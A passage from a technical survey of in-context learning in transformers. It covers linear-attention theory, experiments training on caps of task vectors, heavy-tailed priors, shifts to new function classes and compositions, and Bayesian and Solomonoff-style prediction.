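*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two models on tasks where the output is a fixed nonlinear function of a·x and only the direction a changes from task to task. The "kernel learner" expands each input into a fixed set of nonlinear features and applies linear attention to them. The "feature learner" applies linear attention to the raw inputs and passes the result through a learned curve.

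Both learners were trained on 24 tasks in 32 dimensions, with 1,024 examples per prompt. After 1.2 million training sequences, the kernel learner had the lower error on training tasks, 0.037 against 0.046, but the higher error on new tasks, 0.657 against 0.354. A plausible explanation is that the kernel learner's extra features help it fit the training tasks but leave more dimensions that those tasks don't cover. The 24 tasks can span at most 24 of its 559 feature dimensions, while they miss only 8 of the feature learner's 32.

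The kernel learner also needs on the order of d² examples in the prompt to learn the quadratic part of the function, while the feature learner needs on the order of d to learn the whole function. However, the feature learner is tuned to the prompt length used in training, so longer prompts at test time can make it less accurate.

In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) follow the weights of a linear-attention model throughout training, for finite sizes. The loss is quadratic in the weights, so the weights converge exponentially along each principal direction of the loss, at a rate specific to that direction. With ten-dimensional inputs and 100 examples per prompt, training on 10 prompts brought the training loss close to zero but raised the test loss, while training on 100 prompts lowered the test loss steadily. Every prompt had its own task, so the experiment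 can't distinguish the effect of too few tasks from that of too little data, and 10 prompts are very few for a model with 110 weights. With weight decay, the loss has a single minimum, so training can't later shift to a second solution, and the model can't reproduce the competition between circuits seen in transformers trained on Markov chains.

Kwon and colleagues use similar equations to ask whether varied tasks speed up training. When two training subspaces overlap, the shared directions have twice the weight in C, and the model learns them first. By an approximate calculation, this shortens the initial plateau by up to 17% compared with training on the combined span as one task family.

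### Tests with softmax attention

Lu and colleagues' predicted scaling for training data held up well in softmax networks. They located the double-descent peak at several values of d and fitted the number of sequences at the peak to a power of d. The predicted exponent was 2, and the fitted exponents were 1.66 for a network with attention only, 2.13 for one with two full blocks, and 2.08 for one with three. The predicted dependence on k/d also held in the two-block network, where the gap between new and training tasks followed nearly the same curve for 20, 40 and 80 dimensions.

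The transition did not occur at exactly the same point in the two-block network, whose gap approached zero with fewer tasks than dimensions. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the more powerful architecture needs fewer tasks. If so, the network had learned to use directions absent from its pretraining tasks, which linear attention cannot do. But the gap alone is weak evidence for this, because a network that did equally badly on old and new tasks would also show a small gap.

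Kwon and colleagues tested absent directions more directly by training a six-layer GPT-2-style transformer on noise-free tasks from two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space. With long prompts, its error was close to zero for tasks at every angle between the two subspaces. For tasks tilted out of their span, the error levelled off near the value the theorem gives for linear attention. Success between the subspaces doesn't contradict the Bayesian account, because a noise-free prompt with more than five examples from such a task has probability zero in training, so the training loss doesn't constrain the model's prediction. The order of learning also carried over from linear attention. In a transformer trained on both sparse and ordinary linear regression, the error fell first on the sparse tasks, whose directions the two families share.

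The result extended to some nonlinear functions. When each training prompt used a multiple of one of three cosine functions, the transformer could also learn mixtures of the three. A transformer trained on only one of them did worse the further the test function was from it. Kwon and colleagues call the failure outside the span a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one small architecture.

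The sharp transition for low-rank tasks has not appeared in a softmax model. Takanami and colleagues trained a single softmax layer on 10 tasks in 20 dimensions and varied the rank. As in the linear theory, lower rank reduced the error on training tasks and on new tasks from the same subspace, but the curves showed no break at k = r. On tasks from the full space, the network did worse than random guessing. The linear theory predicts a sharp break only for very long prompts, which the experiment did not include, so a softmax model might still show one. The single-index and solvable-dynamics results have not yet been tested with softmax attention.

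Even a narrow cone of task vectors spans the whole space, so the span condition implies that linear attention trained on such a cone should be able to learn any vector from a long enough prompt. It should do exactly as well on −w as on w, because flipping the sign of every output in the prompt flips the sign of its predictions. Experiments that train transformers on task vectors from a cap of a sphere test whether softmax attention generalises as widely.

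## Test tasks from regions that training left out

When training vectors come from the whole space, a new test vector has training vectors on every side. A harder test removes a region of tasks from training and draws the test tasks from that region. Goddard, Smith and colleagues ran this test in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, using linear regression in ten dimensions.

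The task vectors all have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. The training vectors come from a cap, which contains every vector on the sphere within an angle φ of a fixed direction v. A 15° cap contains only similar tasks, a 90° cap covers half the sphere, and a 180° cap covers all of it. Each training sequence uses a new vector from the cap, so there is no fixed list of tasks to memorise. Each sequence contains 50 input-output pairs, without noise in the main experiment.

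The experimenters trained twelve ten-layer transformers, one for each multiple of 15°, on about 7.4 million sequences each. They tested each network on 5°-wide bands at increasing angles from v. The last band starts at 175°, next to the opposite pole, −v.

### What Bayes' rule predicts at the opposite pole

The optimal forecast under the training prior uses the posterior mean ŵ, an average of the cap's vectors weighted by how well each fits the prompt. Goddard and colleagues argue that ŵ must lie in the cap. If so, the best ŵ can do on a task from outside the cap is match the nearest cap vector, which is on the rim when the task is at the opposite pole.

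That argument contains a mistake, because an average of points on a sphere lies inside the sphere and can point in a direction that the cap excludes. For example, consider two vectors on opposite sides of the rim of a 120° cap. Their average has length one half and points at the opposite pole. With standard Gaussian inputs, the expected squared error is the squared distance between the estimated vector and the true one. If the true vector is at the opposite pole, the error is 0.25 for the average and 1 for either rim vector.

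| Cap half-angle φ | Share of the sphere covered | Error of the nearest cap vector at −v | Smallest error of any average of cap vectors at −v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 3.41 | 2.91 |
| 90° | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 120° | 94% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 150° | 99.97% | 0.27 | 0.02 |

Averaging helps only while the posterior is spread over distant parts of the rim. The random inputs in a prompt make some rim vectors fit better than others, and the posterior concentrates on the best ones as examples accumulate. Without noise, ten examples from an outside task rule out every vector in the cap, so the posterior is undefined. If the noise instead shrinks towards zero, the posterior settles on the cap vector with the smallest error on the prompt. The paper's benchmark is therefore about right for long prompts, even though the argument for it is wrong.

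### A transition near 120°

Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. With caps of about 120° or wider, the error was low and roughly equal in every band, including the one next to the opposite pole. Performance levelled off before training covered the whole sphere.

Goddard and colleagues located the transition by dividing the standard deviation of the error across bands by its mean. This ratio drops sharply as φ increases, so the choice of cut-off matters little. The transition angle is still only approximate, because the networks' values of φ are 15° apart.

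In a later experiment, they count an error below 0.04 at the opposite pole as good generalisation. No average of vectors from a 120° or 135° cap can achieve an error that low, so a network that does must be using some method other than averaging training tasks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) reports a related division inside small transformers trained on sequences from latent tasks. The networks form weighted averages of learned task vectors on familiar tasks, in line with Bayes' rule, but on unfamiliar tasks their internal representations lie in a subspace nearly orthogonal to those vectors.

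Some generalisation appears below 120°. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more did better near the opposite pole than the nearest vector in the cap would. They also succeeded on vectors shorter than any in training. A Bayesian predictor whose prior allows only task vectors of length 1 would have an error of at least 0.25 on a vector of length 0.5, however long the prompt. The paper reports success outside the training lengths only for shorter vectors.

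The specialised transformers beat least squares on short prompts from their own cap. Least squares cannot determine ten weights from fewer than ten examples, so its usual form picks the shortest weight vector that fits, and its average error after five examples is 0.5. For a 15° cap, the average training vector gives an error of about 0.055 without any examples. On long prompts, the 15° network did worse than least squares, whose error falls to exactly zero after ten noise-free examples. Networks above the transition performed much like least squares at all prompt lengths, though their error never reached zero.

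Early in training, networks trained on narrow caps use an even cruder rule that relies only on each input's component along v. A network trained on a 45° cap at first had about the same loss as one given only that component, and it learned to use the other directions later.

With a noise variance of 0.25, the transition moved to about 135°. This is plausibly because noisy examples give less information about the task, so knowing the cap remains useful for longer and specialisation lowers the training loss more.

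### The number of tasks and other variations

The cap's width measures how much the training tasks differ, whereas Raventós and colleagues had varied the number of tasks. To study both together, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, four for each combination of the twelve widths and ten list lengths, which ranged from 4 to 2,048 vectors. They divided each error by the largest possible error on that test and called the result low if it was below 0.01. The networks fell into three regimes.

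| Regime | New tasks near the cap's centre | Tasks near the opposite pole | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-weights learning | High error | High error | Short lists |
| Generalisation within the cap | Low error | High error | Long lists, narrow caps |
| Generalisation to the whole sphere | Low error | Low error | Long lists, wide caps |

The boundary of the last regime is diagonal, so a longer list can partly make up for a narrower cap. "In-weights learning" here means that a network fits its training tasks but fails on new tasks, even those from the same cap.

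The test at the cap's centre is harder than it sounds, because the test vectors have training vectors all around them but none close by. In ten dimensions, nearly all the vectors in a cap are far from its centre. In a 45° cap, only about five in a billion lie within 5° of the centre, so a list of 2,048 training vectors will almost certainly contain none that close.

Depth didn't visibly affect the transition, which occurred near 120° in networks of two, three and ten layers trained on 2,048 tasks. Changing the number of dimensions, even to as few as three, didn't move it either, whereas the task-diversity threshold for list length had risen with dimension.

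Other kinds of task gave similar transitions at different angles:

- When the output was a yes-or-no label instead of a number, the transition came at about 135°.
- When each task was a small neural network with 12 weights, the angle depended on how the experimenters drew the weights. It was about 135° when each layer's weights came from their own sphere, and about 60° when all 12 came from one sphere.
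- When the inputs came from a cap and the task vectors from the whole sphere, there was a noisier transition at about 105°.

The 60° result is hard to compare with the others because the weights of the output layer are small near the poles of the single sphere, so the tasks there resemble one another.

### How far outside is the opposite pole?

A 120° cap in ten dimensions leaves out only 6% of the sphere. Its vectors span all ten dimensions, and about 94% of them have their opposite in the cap too. The networks that generalised everywhere had therefore trained on almost the whole task space, although the tasks near −v were at least 55° from any they had trained on.

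The small size of the missing region may explain why these networks did not specialise. Before the first example, the best forecast uses the average training vector, and the squared length of that vector is the reduction in error from knowing the cap. This reduction is 0.067 for a 90° cap, 0.015 for a 105° cap and 0.0014 for a 120° cap, compared with an error of 1 for a forecaster who assumes the whole sphere. Learning where a 120° cap ends would therefore barely reduce a network's training error.

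This can't be the full explanation, because the transition stays near 120° in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere. Knowing about the cap there saves 0.0625 before the first example, over 40 times as much as in ten dimensions. Neither the share of tasks covered nor this saving explains why the angle stays the same. Goddard and colleagues leave a theory of the transition to future work.

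Longer training might also change the result. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) analyses documents drawn from a finite mixture of topics. In that setting, a general predictor is available early in training, and a specialised one emerges only after the training tokens outnumber the parameters of the process that generates the data. Goddard and colleagues trained all their networks for 58,000 steps and describe them as converged. Much longer runs with caps between 120° and 165° would show whether networks eventually specialise when doing so gives only a small benefit.

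*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* suggests that apparent successes outside the training distribution occur because the test task lies in the span of the training tasks. Even a 15° cap meets that condition, and linear attention trained on such a cap, with 49 examples per prompt, would have an error of only about 0.05 at −v. Full transformers trained on narrow caps did not generalise like this, so the span of the training tasks is not enough to predict what they will learn.

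In the subspace experiments, the Gaussian prior gives a vector and its opposite equal density, but a cap narrower than 90° never contains both. Training on a narrow cap together with the opposite cap would test whether including opposites is what matters.

Task vectors drawn from a cap still span every dimension of the space. In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) instead trained transformers on task vectors or inputs from only half the dimensions of a 20-dimensional space. The networks failed in the other half, where least squares still works. So the networks trained on wide caps may match the error of least squares on the sphere without using least squares as a general procedure.

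### Rare tasks and heavy-tailed priors

Many unfamiliar tasks are rare in training rather than absent. Azizian and Hasan, in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, ask how quickly a Bayesian predictor identifies such a task. They measure the gap between a candidate task and the true task θ* by the Rényi divergence per observation, a relative of KL divergence that is zero when the two generate the same data. After a prompt of T observations, the average divergence under the posterior is at most

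[(1 + ρ) / ((1 − ρ)T)] · log 1/π(θ*) + a term of order (log T)/T,

where π is the prior density and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the version of the divergence. The rarer the true task, the larger the bound.

This favours priors with heavy tails, whose density falls slowly far from the centre. For a task at θ* = 1, log 1/π(θ*) is 1.4 under a standard Gaussian and 1.8 under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. At θ* = 6, it is 18.9 under the Gaussian and 7.7 under the t-distribution. The advantage matters most for short prompts and very rare tasks, because the remaining term is nearly the same for every prior and shrinks more slowly with T than the prior-dependent term.

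If the prior gives the true task no density, a more general version of the theorem adds a lasting penalty for the misspecified prior, which depends on the KL divergence from the true task to a task the prior allows. For a 120° cap with a noise variance of 0.25, the divergence from the task at the opposite pole to the nearest allowed task is 2 nats per example. Azizian and Hasan cite the cap experiments as evidence that in-context learning can struggle on such tasks. The narrow-cap results fit this, but the wide-cap networks did well on tasks where the theorem doesn't guarantee that a Bayesian predictor would.

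However, a heavy-tailed prior may require many more training tasks. This follows from a second theorem, which bounds the gap between a network's loss on its N training sequences, each from its own task, and its expected loss on new sequences from the same prior. The bound shrinks as 1/√N, but it is larger when the prior has fewer finite moments. For very small failure probabilities δ, it grows as δ^(−1/q), where q is the highest whole-number moment that exists. With δ at one in 10,000, this factor is 100 for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and 2.8 for one with ten. The bound also grows when earlier observations in a sequence strongly influence later ones.

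To test this trade-off, Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on eight-dimensional regression tasks drawn from priors with equal variance but different tails. They drew the test tasks from a Gaussian and shifted its centre away from the prior's. With unlimited training tasks, light-tailed priors gave the best results for small shifts and heavy-tailed priors for large ones. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails disappeared.

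Heavy tails also helped under large shifts when the network had to predict random processes that drift back towards a mean, and with these processes they did little harm to performance on familiar tasks. In a family of processes with long memory, cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when the memory was strongest but barely changed it when the memory was weakest.

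These experiments support the practical advice more than the theorem about identifying tasks. Ridge regression, the exact Bayesian predictor for the Gaussian prior, still predicts well under large shifts. For a task vector of length 10, far out in the Gaussian's tail, ridge regression's pull towards zero adds less than 0.003 to the squared error after 63 examples. In the experiments, its error stayed constant as the shift grew, while the transformers gained less and less from longer prompts. Slow convergence of the Bayesian posterior therefore can't explain why the Gaussian-trained transformers did poorly. More likely, their training included few prompts from large task vectors, and they departed from Bayes' rule on such prompts.

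Another of Azizian and Hasan's results supports the same conclusion. Widening the Gaussian prior raises its density far from the centre, which lowers the theorem's bound for distant tasks. But when they varied the width, wider priors worsened performance on familiar tasks and did not change it on distant ones.

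## New function classes and new combinations of known tasks

When a network is trained on regression vectors from a cap of the sphere, the test functions are still linear, even if their vectors come from the part of the sphere that training left out. Other experiments change the kind of function, for example by training a network on linear functions and testing it on quadratic ones, or by training it on several kinds and testing it on a combination. A Bayesian predictor can then at best find the closest function in its prior.

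### Choosing among trained families

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of function families. Given a prompt from one of these families, the network picked the right family and fitted a function from it almost as well as possible. A related workshop paper, *Can Transformers In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?*, reports that not knowing the family in advance barely increased the error when the families were equally common in training. For families that were rare in training, the error did not always fall as the prompt got longer.

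The networks did badly on functions outside the trained families, such as weighted averages of trained functions and more extreme versions of those functions. The failure on weighted averages is more surprising, because the networks had learned both of the functions being averaged. *Can Transformer Models Generalize Via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?* concludes that in-context learning may depend more on what the pretraining mixture covers than on any general ability to learn new functions.

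### A linear learner meets a parabola

Suppose a network has learned to fit straight lines and nothing else, and the prompt contains five points from y = x²: (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The inputs are symmetric around zero, so the slope of the best line is

Σ xy / Σ x² = (−8 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 8) / 10 = 0.

The best-fitting line is therefore the constant 2, the average output. At x = 3 the network would predict 2, but the right answer is 9.

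More examples don't help, because with standard Gaussian inputs the best linear fit to x² is the constant y = 1, and its expected squared error is 2, the entire variance of x². If the trained functions have no intercept, as in most regression experiments, the best slope is still zero and the network ends up predicting zero everywhere. For linear attention, this follows from the prediction formula, since the vector b becomes the average of x³, which tends to zero as examples are added.

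The result depends heavily on the inputs. If they were spread evenly between 1 and 2, the line y = 3x − 2.17 would account for 99.3% of the variance of x². An experimenter who tested the network only in that range might conclude that it had learned quadratic functions. So before counting success on a new function class as new learning, one has to check how well functions from the trained class could fit the same data.

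### Fitting the trained kind of function

In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment with 20-dimensional Gaussian inputs. They trained three GPT-2-style models: one on linear functions, one on quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared inputs) and one on random two-layer neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They then tested each model on all three classes, with up to about 100 examples in the prompt.

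Each network's error came close to zero on the function class it was trained on. On the other classes, its error approached that of an ordinary model of its training class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. For the network trained on linear functions, the comparison was a single linear layer trained for 1,000 steps on the prompt's examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that in-context learning fits a function from the pretraining class to the examples, whatever rule produced them.

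If two methods both fail on a task, matching error curves are weak evidence that they work the same way. On a quadratic task, a linear fit to a long prompt has almost the same error as a predictor that always answers zero, so comparing errors can't show whether a network is fitting a line or just answering zero.

A better clue is that, on unfamiliar tasks, the error of the networks trained on linear and quadratic functions peaked at exactly 20 examples. A linear function with 20 weights can fit 20 points exactly, even if the true rule isn't linear. But this often requires very large weights, which make predictions for new inputs very inaccurate. If the networks weren't fitting the examples, there would be no reason for their error to peak at 20.

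Wang and colleagues also checked whether more training tasks would help, as they did in the experiments of Raventós and colleagues. They trained networks on up to a million linear vectors, far above the threshold of 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵, and found no improvement on quadratic functions or ReLU networks. They overstate this result by presenting it as a refutation of the earlier finding, because Raventós and colleagues tested new vectors from the same Gaussian, and even a million linear functions provide no information about squares.

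In another experiment, they trained a single network on all three classes and tested it on four others: square-root, cubic, linear-plus-quadratic and sigmoid-network functions. It did about as well as whichever of the three specialised networks did best. To judge such results, it helps to know how much of each function the simpler classes can capture. For standard Gaussian inputs and weights, their best fits account for the following shares of the average squared output.

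| Test function | Best linear fit | Best quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0% | 100% |
| Cubic | 60% | 0% |
| Linear plus quadratic | 25% | 75% |
| Two-layer ReLU network | 50% | about 33% |

A network that can only fit linear functions could remove more than half of the error on cubic functions without learning anything about cubes. Training on linear functions and testing on quadratic ones is the cleanest test, because a linear fit captures nothing of a quadratic function. The network trained on ReLU networks has the reverse problem, because two ReLU units can reproduce a linear function exactly. Linear functions therefore lie within the support of its prior, even though its training distribution would almost never produce one.

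The linear-plus-quadratic test is especially informative because both parts occurred in training. The combined function has only 40 weights, so 40 noise-free examples are enough to determine it. The network trained on all three classes could fit either part but evidently did not add them together.

Wang and colleagues explain this choice with a theorem about mixtures of linear tasks. The theorem describes the exact minimiser of the training loss, which follows Bayes' rule by giving a component of the mixture more weight if it fits the examples better and if its inputs resemble those in the prompt. Their numerical check also uses the exact formula, so the evidence that real networks behave this way comes from the experiments on the four new classes.

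### New labels for a familiar rule

Language models can classify film reviews even if the prompt replaces "positive" and "negative" with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". Some researchers have taken this as evidence that the models learn a new task. Wang and colleagues tested another explanation, that the models find an earlier example similar to the query and copy its label.

The first experiment isolated copying. Each input was one of five items in a long artificial vocabulary, and its label was the item s places further down the list. The shift s changed from one prompt to the next. A network only has to find an earlier occurrence of the query and copy what followed. The researchers trained three networks, with shifts of 50–150, 50–250 and 50–450, and tested them on shifts of 500–600, where every label was new. Networks trained on wider ranges of shifts had lower error. The network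 trained on the widest range also had more attention heads that matched the current item to its earlier occurrences.

In a harder version, the network had to learn which label was correct before copying it. A hidden linear function of the input determined the correct label from a handful of options, and a shift again determined which vocabulary items served as labels. Training with more shifts again improved performance on labels the network had never encountered. But when the hidden function was quadratic instead, additional labels in training made no difference, so the network could attach new labels to a familiar rule but couldn't learn the new rule.

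Wang and colleagues therefore don't regard unseen labels as new tasks, though this depends partly on how a new task is defined. Prompts with those labels had probability zero in training, so Bayes' rule with the training prior doesn't explain why the network handled them correctly. It had learned to copy, an operation that works on any label. The quadratic rule, where they found the failure, is the most extreme case they could have chosen, since a linear rule can't even approximate it.

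A similar test used Llama-3-8B, a language model released in 2024. A random linear function of 30 of the 4,096 numbers that represent each word determined which of ten labels was correct. With up to 1,000 examples, the model's accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, although it did much better when it could copy the answer. A small network trained on this kind of task solved it, so the task is learnable. But the 30 numbers have no particular meaning in language, so the model's failure to find a pattern in them is weak evidence about how it would do on new tasks that people might write in words.

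### New combinations of trained features

Panwar and colleagues obtained a much more positive result with functions built from products. Ten input variables form 55 pairwise products, counting squares. Each function class consists of weighted sums of a particular ten of these products, so there are about 29 billion possible classes. They trained transformers on between 10 and 5,000 of these classes, with new weights for every function, and tested them on classes left out of training.

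Three standard methods served as baselines. Least squares on the correct ten products needs only ten examples, but those products must be specified in advance. Least squares on all 55 products works for every class but needs 55 examples. Lasso, a method that favours solutions with few nonzero weights, also considers all 55 products and usually needs fewer examples.

With few training classes, the networks did badly on new ones. As the number of classes grew, their error on new classes fell to about that of least squares on all 55 products, and eventually approached that of Lasso. Their error on the training classes rose at the same time, until it was the same for old and new classes. With enough classes, the networks behaved like one trained on the full range of classes.

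This departs from the Bayesian predictor for the training list, which needs at most 11 noise-free examples to determine a training function exactly, because by then only the correct set of ten products still fits. The networks trained on many classes lack this advantage, but their method works on all of them. As in linear regression, some networks generalised during training and later lost the ability. Panwar and colleagues report similar results for sums of waves.

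A nearby training class doesn't explain the success. Even with 5,000 training classes, a new class typically shares at most six or seven of its ten products with any of them. Fitting the nearest training class would leave out three or four terms and produce a large error.

With 100 or more training classes, however, each of the 55 products almost certainly occurs in at least one, so the new classes were new combinations of familiar products. The experiment gives no reason to expect success on, say, products of three inputs. The result fits Xie and colleagues' conjecture that networks might succeed on recombinations, which their own experiment did not test.

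### Prompts that break one of the rules

Formal languages offer another way to separate a task into parts. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) defines each language by several rules that must all hold, and gives a network a prompt that already breaks one of them. For example, a language might require equal numbers of a's and b's, with all the a's first. A prompt that starts with b permanently breaks the second rule, but the network can still satisfy the first by completing the string so that it has equal numbers of each letter.

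When every language in a mixture gives a prompt zero probability, the posterior over languages is undefined. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes transformers that were trained for implicit Bayesian inference and still generalised compositionally in this situation. The paper's hypothesis is that transformers learn general algorithms in addition to fitting the training mixture.

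Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, report the same kind of result and make the stronger claim that no form of generalised Bayesian inference that uses only the training data can explain it. This seems right if the prior is limited to the training mixture, because there is then no posterior from which to derive an answer. Someone could always propose a wider prior that treats each rule as a separate hypothesis, but that prior would come from outside the training mixture, and the training data would not single it out.

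They also studied prompts for which the posterior exists but every hypothesis is wrong. On these prompts, the transformers were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single component of the mixture. This can be an advantage, as in the example of the fair coin, where the forecast is right only if the two candidate biases have equal weight. The note *A Research Question* uses a similar example to argue that training hardly determines what a network will do on such prompts.

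Feder and Urbanke's coin experiment suggests that the advantage can be small, since their transformer assigned nearly as much probability to the wrong bias as exact Bayesian inference did. Ujváry and colleagues compare the transformers' behaviour to Bayesian updating with a reduced learning rate. Reducing the rate usually only delays the collapse onto one hypothesis, so any advantage might disappear on long prompts.

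### What the architecture adds

Tong and colleagues argue that when the training data don't determine a network's answer to a prompt, the architecture does. They work out the consequences for a familiar task that comes with an unfamiliar instruction. Their argument has four steps.

1. The training loss places no restriction on forecasts for prompts that pretraining can't produce.
2. The network still gives a forecast for every prompt. An instruction reaches it as a list of numbers, and its layers compute an output from any such list.
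3. The standard components of a transformer are smooth functions of these numbers. Along a straight line from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one, the scores that compare one task with another therefore change smoothly and stay finite. The scores at the end of the line supply the values missing from Bayes' rule.
4. If the whole prompt uses the same unfamiliar instruction, it shifts the odds between tasks by one fixed amount, while each example adds new evidence for the intended task.

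With N examples, the error of this extended Bayesian predictor is then roughly at most

β · exp(−αN + L · d),

where α is the evidence per example, d is the distance between the two instructions, L measures how quickly the scores change along the way, and β is a constant. In one of their test settings, each example supplies 1.35 nats of evidence on average. An instruction that shifted the odds by 10 nats towards the wrong task would be outweighed after about eight examples. If every example came with a different unfamiliar instruction, the shifts could add up as fast as the evidence, and more examples might not help.

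The third step is weaker than it may seem. Tong and colleagues point out that a smooth function can be zero at every familiar instruction and arbitrarily large at an unfamiliar one. Adding such a function to the network's scores would leave its training behaviour unchanged but could reverse its answer to the new instruction. Smoothness ensures that the network has a definite answer there, but the rate at which the scores change must also be limited for that answer to be sensible.

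Their measurements suggest these limits matter. They trained small transformers on three kinds of modular arithmetic and compared them with the extended Bayesian predictor along lines between instructions, using prompts with 64 examples. The largest difference in probability averaged 0.10 when an instruction's distance from the familiar one was a quarter of the typical distance between familiar instructions, 0.46 at the full typical distance, and 0.56 at four times that distance. The theory's exponential improvement applies to the extended predictor, so it gives little assurance about the network on distant instructions.

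### Splitting a new task into known steps

None of this helps if the task is missing from the prior, because the extended predictor still gives it zero probability. Tong and colleagues propose that a network can still carry out such a task if a plan divides it into steps the network has already learned.

Their test used arithmetic modulo 17. Training included the functions x + 1, 2x and x − 3, but not 2x − 1, which results from applying them in that order. The test compared three ways for the network to compute 2x − 1: answering directly, following the three trained steps, or following another three-step plan whose first two steps, x + 2 and 2x − 2, never occurred in training. The table gives the average error rates.

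| Examples in the prompt | Direct answer | Three trained steps | Plan with two untrained steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.456 | 0.877 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.072 | 0.877 |
| 16 | 0.963 | 0.016 | 0.904 |
| 64 | 0.965 | 0.008 | 0.898 |

The direct answers were no better than guessing, which would be wrong 94% of the time. A network that chose one of its trained functions would do about as badly, since none of them agrees with 2x − 1 on more than one of the 17 inputs. The plan with untrained steps shows that writing down intermediate results is not enough by itself.

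When the network has been trained on every step, the errors of the steps add up. At 64 examples, the error rates of the three steps sum to 0.0079, almost exactly the error of the final answer, so a long plan needs every step to be reliable. Here the researchers supplied the plan, and the examples included the intermediate results, so the network never had to discover how to break the task down. It performed a new task through a series of predictions that each belonged to a task from its training.

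### Why some recombinations fail

Most of these results are compatible. A network trained on linear functions has seen no squares, while Panwar and colleagues' networks had seen every product they needed. The tension is between two results on new combinations of familiar parts. Wang and colleagues' network could not add a linear function to a quadratic one, but Panwar and colleagues' networks handled new sets of ten products.

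The likely reason is how often training required the networks to combine parts in different ways. Wang and colleagues trained on three separate classes and never on a sum of two. Every function in Panwar and colleagues' experiment was a sum, and the largest training lists contained thousands of different sets of terms. Panwar and colleagues' results support this explanation. With only ten training classes, around 48 of the 55 products would typically have occurred in training, but performance on new classes was still poor, so knowing most of the parts was not enough. Tong and colleagues also never composed their functions in training, and the direct answers failed.

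This also makes it harder to say what it means for a network to be confined to its pretraining class. Panwar and colleagues trained their networks on only a tiny fraction of the possible short sums of the 55 products, and a Bayesian predictor for just those training sums would not have generalized to the rest. One could still describe the networks as confined to the class of all such sums. But if the class is defined afterwards as whatever the network turns out to handle, the claim that the network can't leave it is true by definition.

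A direct test would be to fix the function classes in advance and train a network on many sums of two classes, such as linear plus sine and quadratic plus cosine, leaving out one pair whose members both appear in other sums. Varying the number of pairs in training would show whether the ability to add a new pair appears above some threshold, as it did for sets of products.

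## Training on wider priors and inferring the prior from data

Panwar and colleagues' networks handled new sets of products only after training on many other sets. Someone who expects unfamiliar tasks can likewise train a network on a wider prior. They can also let the network infer the prior from data in its prompt, or design a prior for one particular use. These methods let networks handle many more tasks, but each has drawbacks and limits.

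### Allowing for changes within a sequence

Feder and Urbanke's networks, trained on sources that never change, performed poorly when a source changed partway through a sequence. The obvious remedy is to include changing sources in training, as Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) did in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, using coins whose bias jumps to a new value at unmarked points. They tried four rules for placing the jumps, and for two of them an exact Bayesian predictor is fast enough to serve as a benchmark.

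Under one of these rules, the bias changes at the midpoint of the sequence with probability 1/2. If it does, the same rule applies separately to each half, and so on down to single tosses. The exact predictor for this rule, partition tree weighting, averages over all the ways the rule can divide the sequence.

This wider prior adds little log loss. A coin that never changes still has half the prior weight, so allowing for changes adds at most 1 bit over the whole sequence. A coin that changes only at the midpoint has a weight of 1/8, which adds at most 3 bits. Suppose the bias is 0.2 for 128 tosses and 0.8 for the next 128. Including the loss from learning both biases, partition tree weighting loses at most about 9 bits compared with a forecaster who knows both biases and when the change happens. A Bayesian predictor that assumes one unknown bias loses about 75.

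An LSTM trained on sequences from this rule matched the exact predictor's average loss over 10,000 new sequences of 256 tosses. A Bayesian algorithm with a different assumption about when changes occur did worse on the same sequences, so the LSTM had apparently learned the halving rule and not just that coins can change. Genewein and colleagues report that transformers can also closely approximate the exact predictors.

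This prior covers every sequence of biases, because it allows a change after every toss, but it gives some patterns very little weight. A single change after toss 100 doesn't fall on a midpoint, so the predictor has to assemble it from seven blocks. That partition has a prior weight of 2⁻¹³, and the predictor must also learn a bias in each block. A bias that drifts slightly on every toss fits exactly only if every toss is its own segment. That partition has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁵⁵ and always forecasts 1/2, so including it in the prior is of no practical use.

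### A prior over all programs

The widest prior in common use covers everything a computer can generate. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the sequence. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long has prior weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), and the probability that a sequence begins with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summing over programs whose output begins with x.

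The forecast for the next symbol a is M(xa)/M(x), which is the posterior predictive for this prior. The general regret bound for Bayesian mixtures implies that the predictor incurs at most N bits of extra log loss on a sequence generated by an N-bit program, however long the sequence is. If the program is deterministic, the predictor makes fewer than N mistakes in total.

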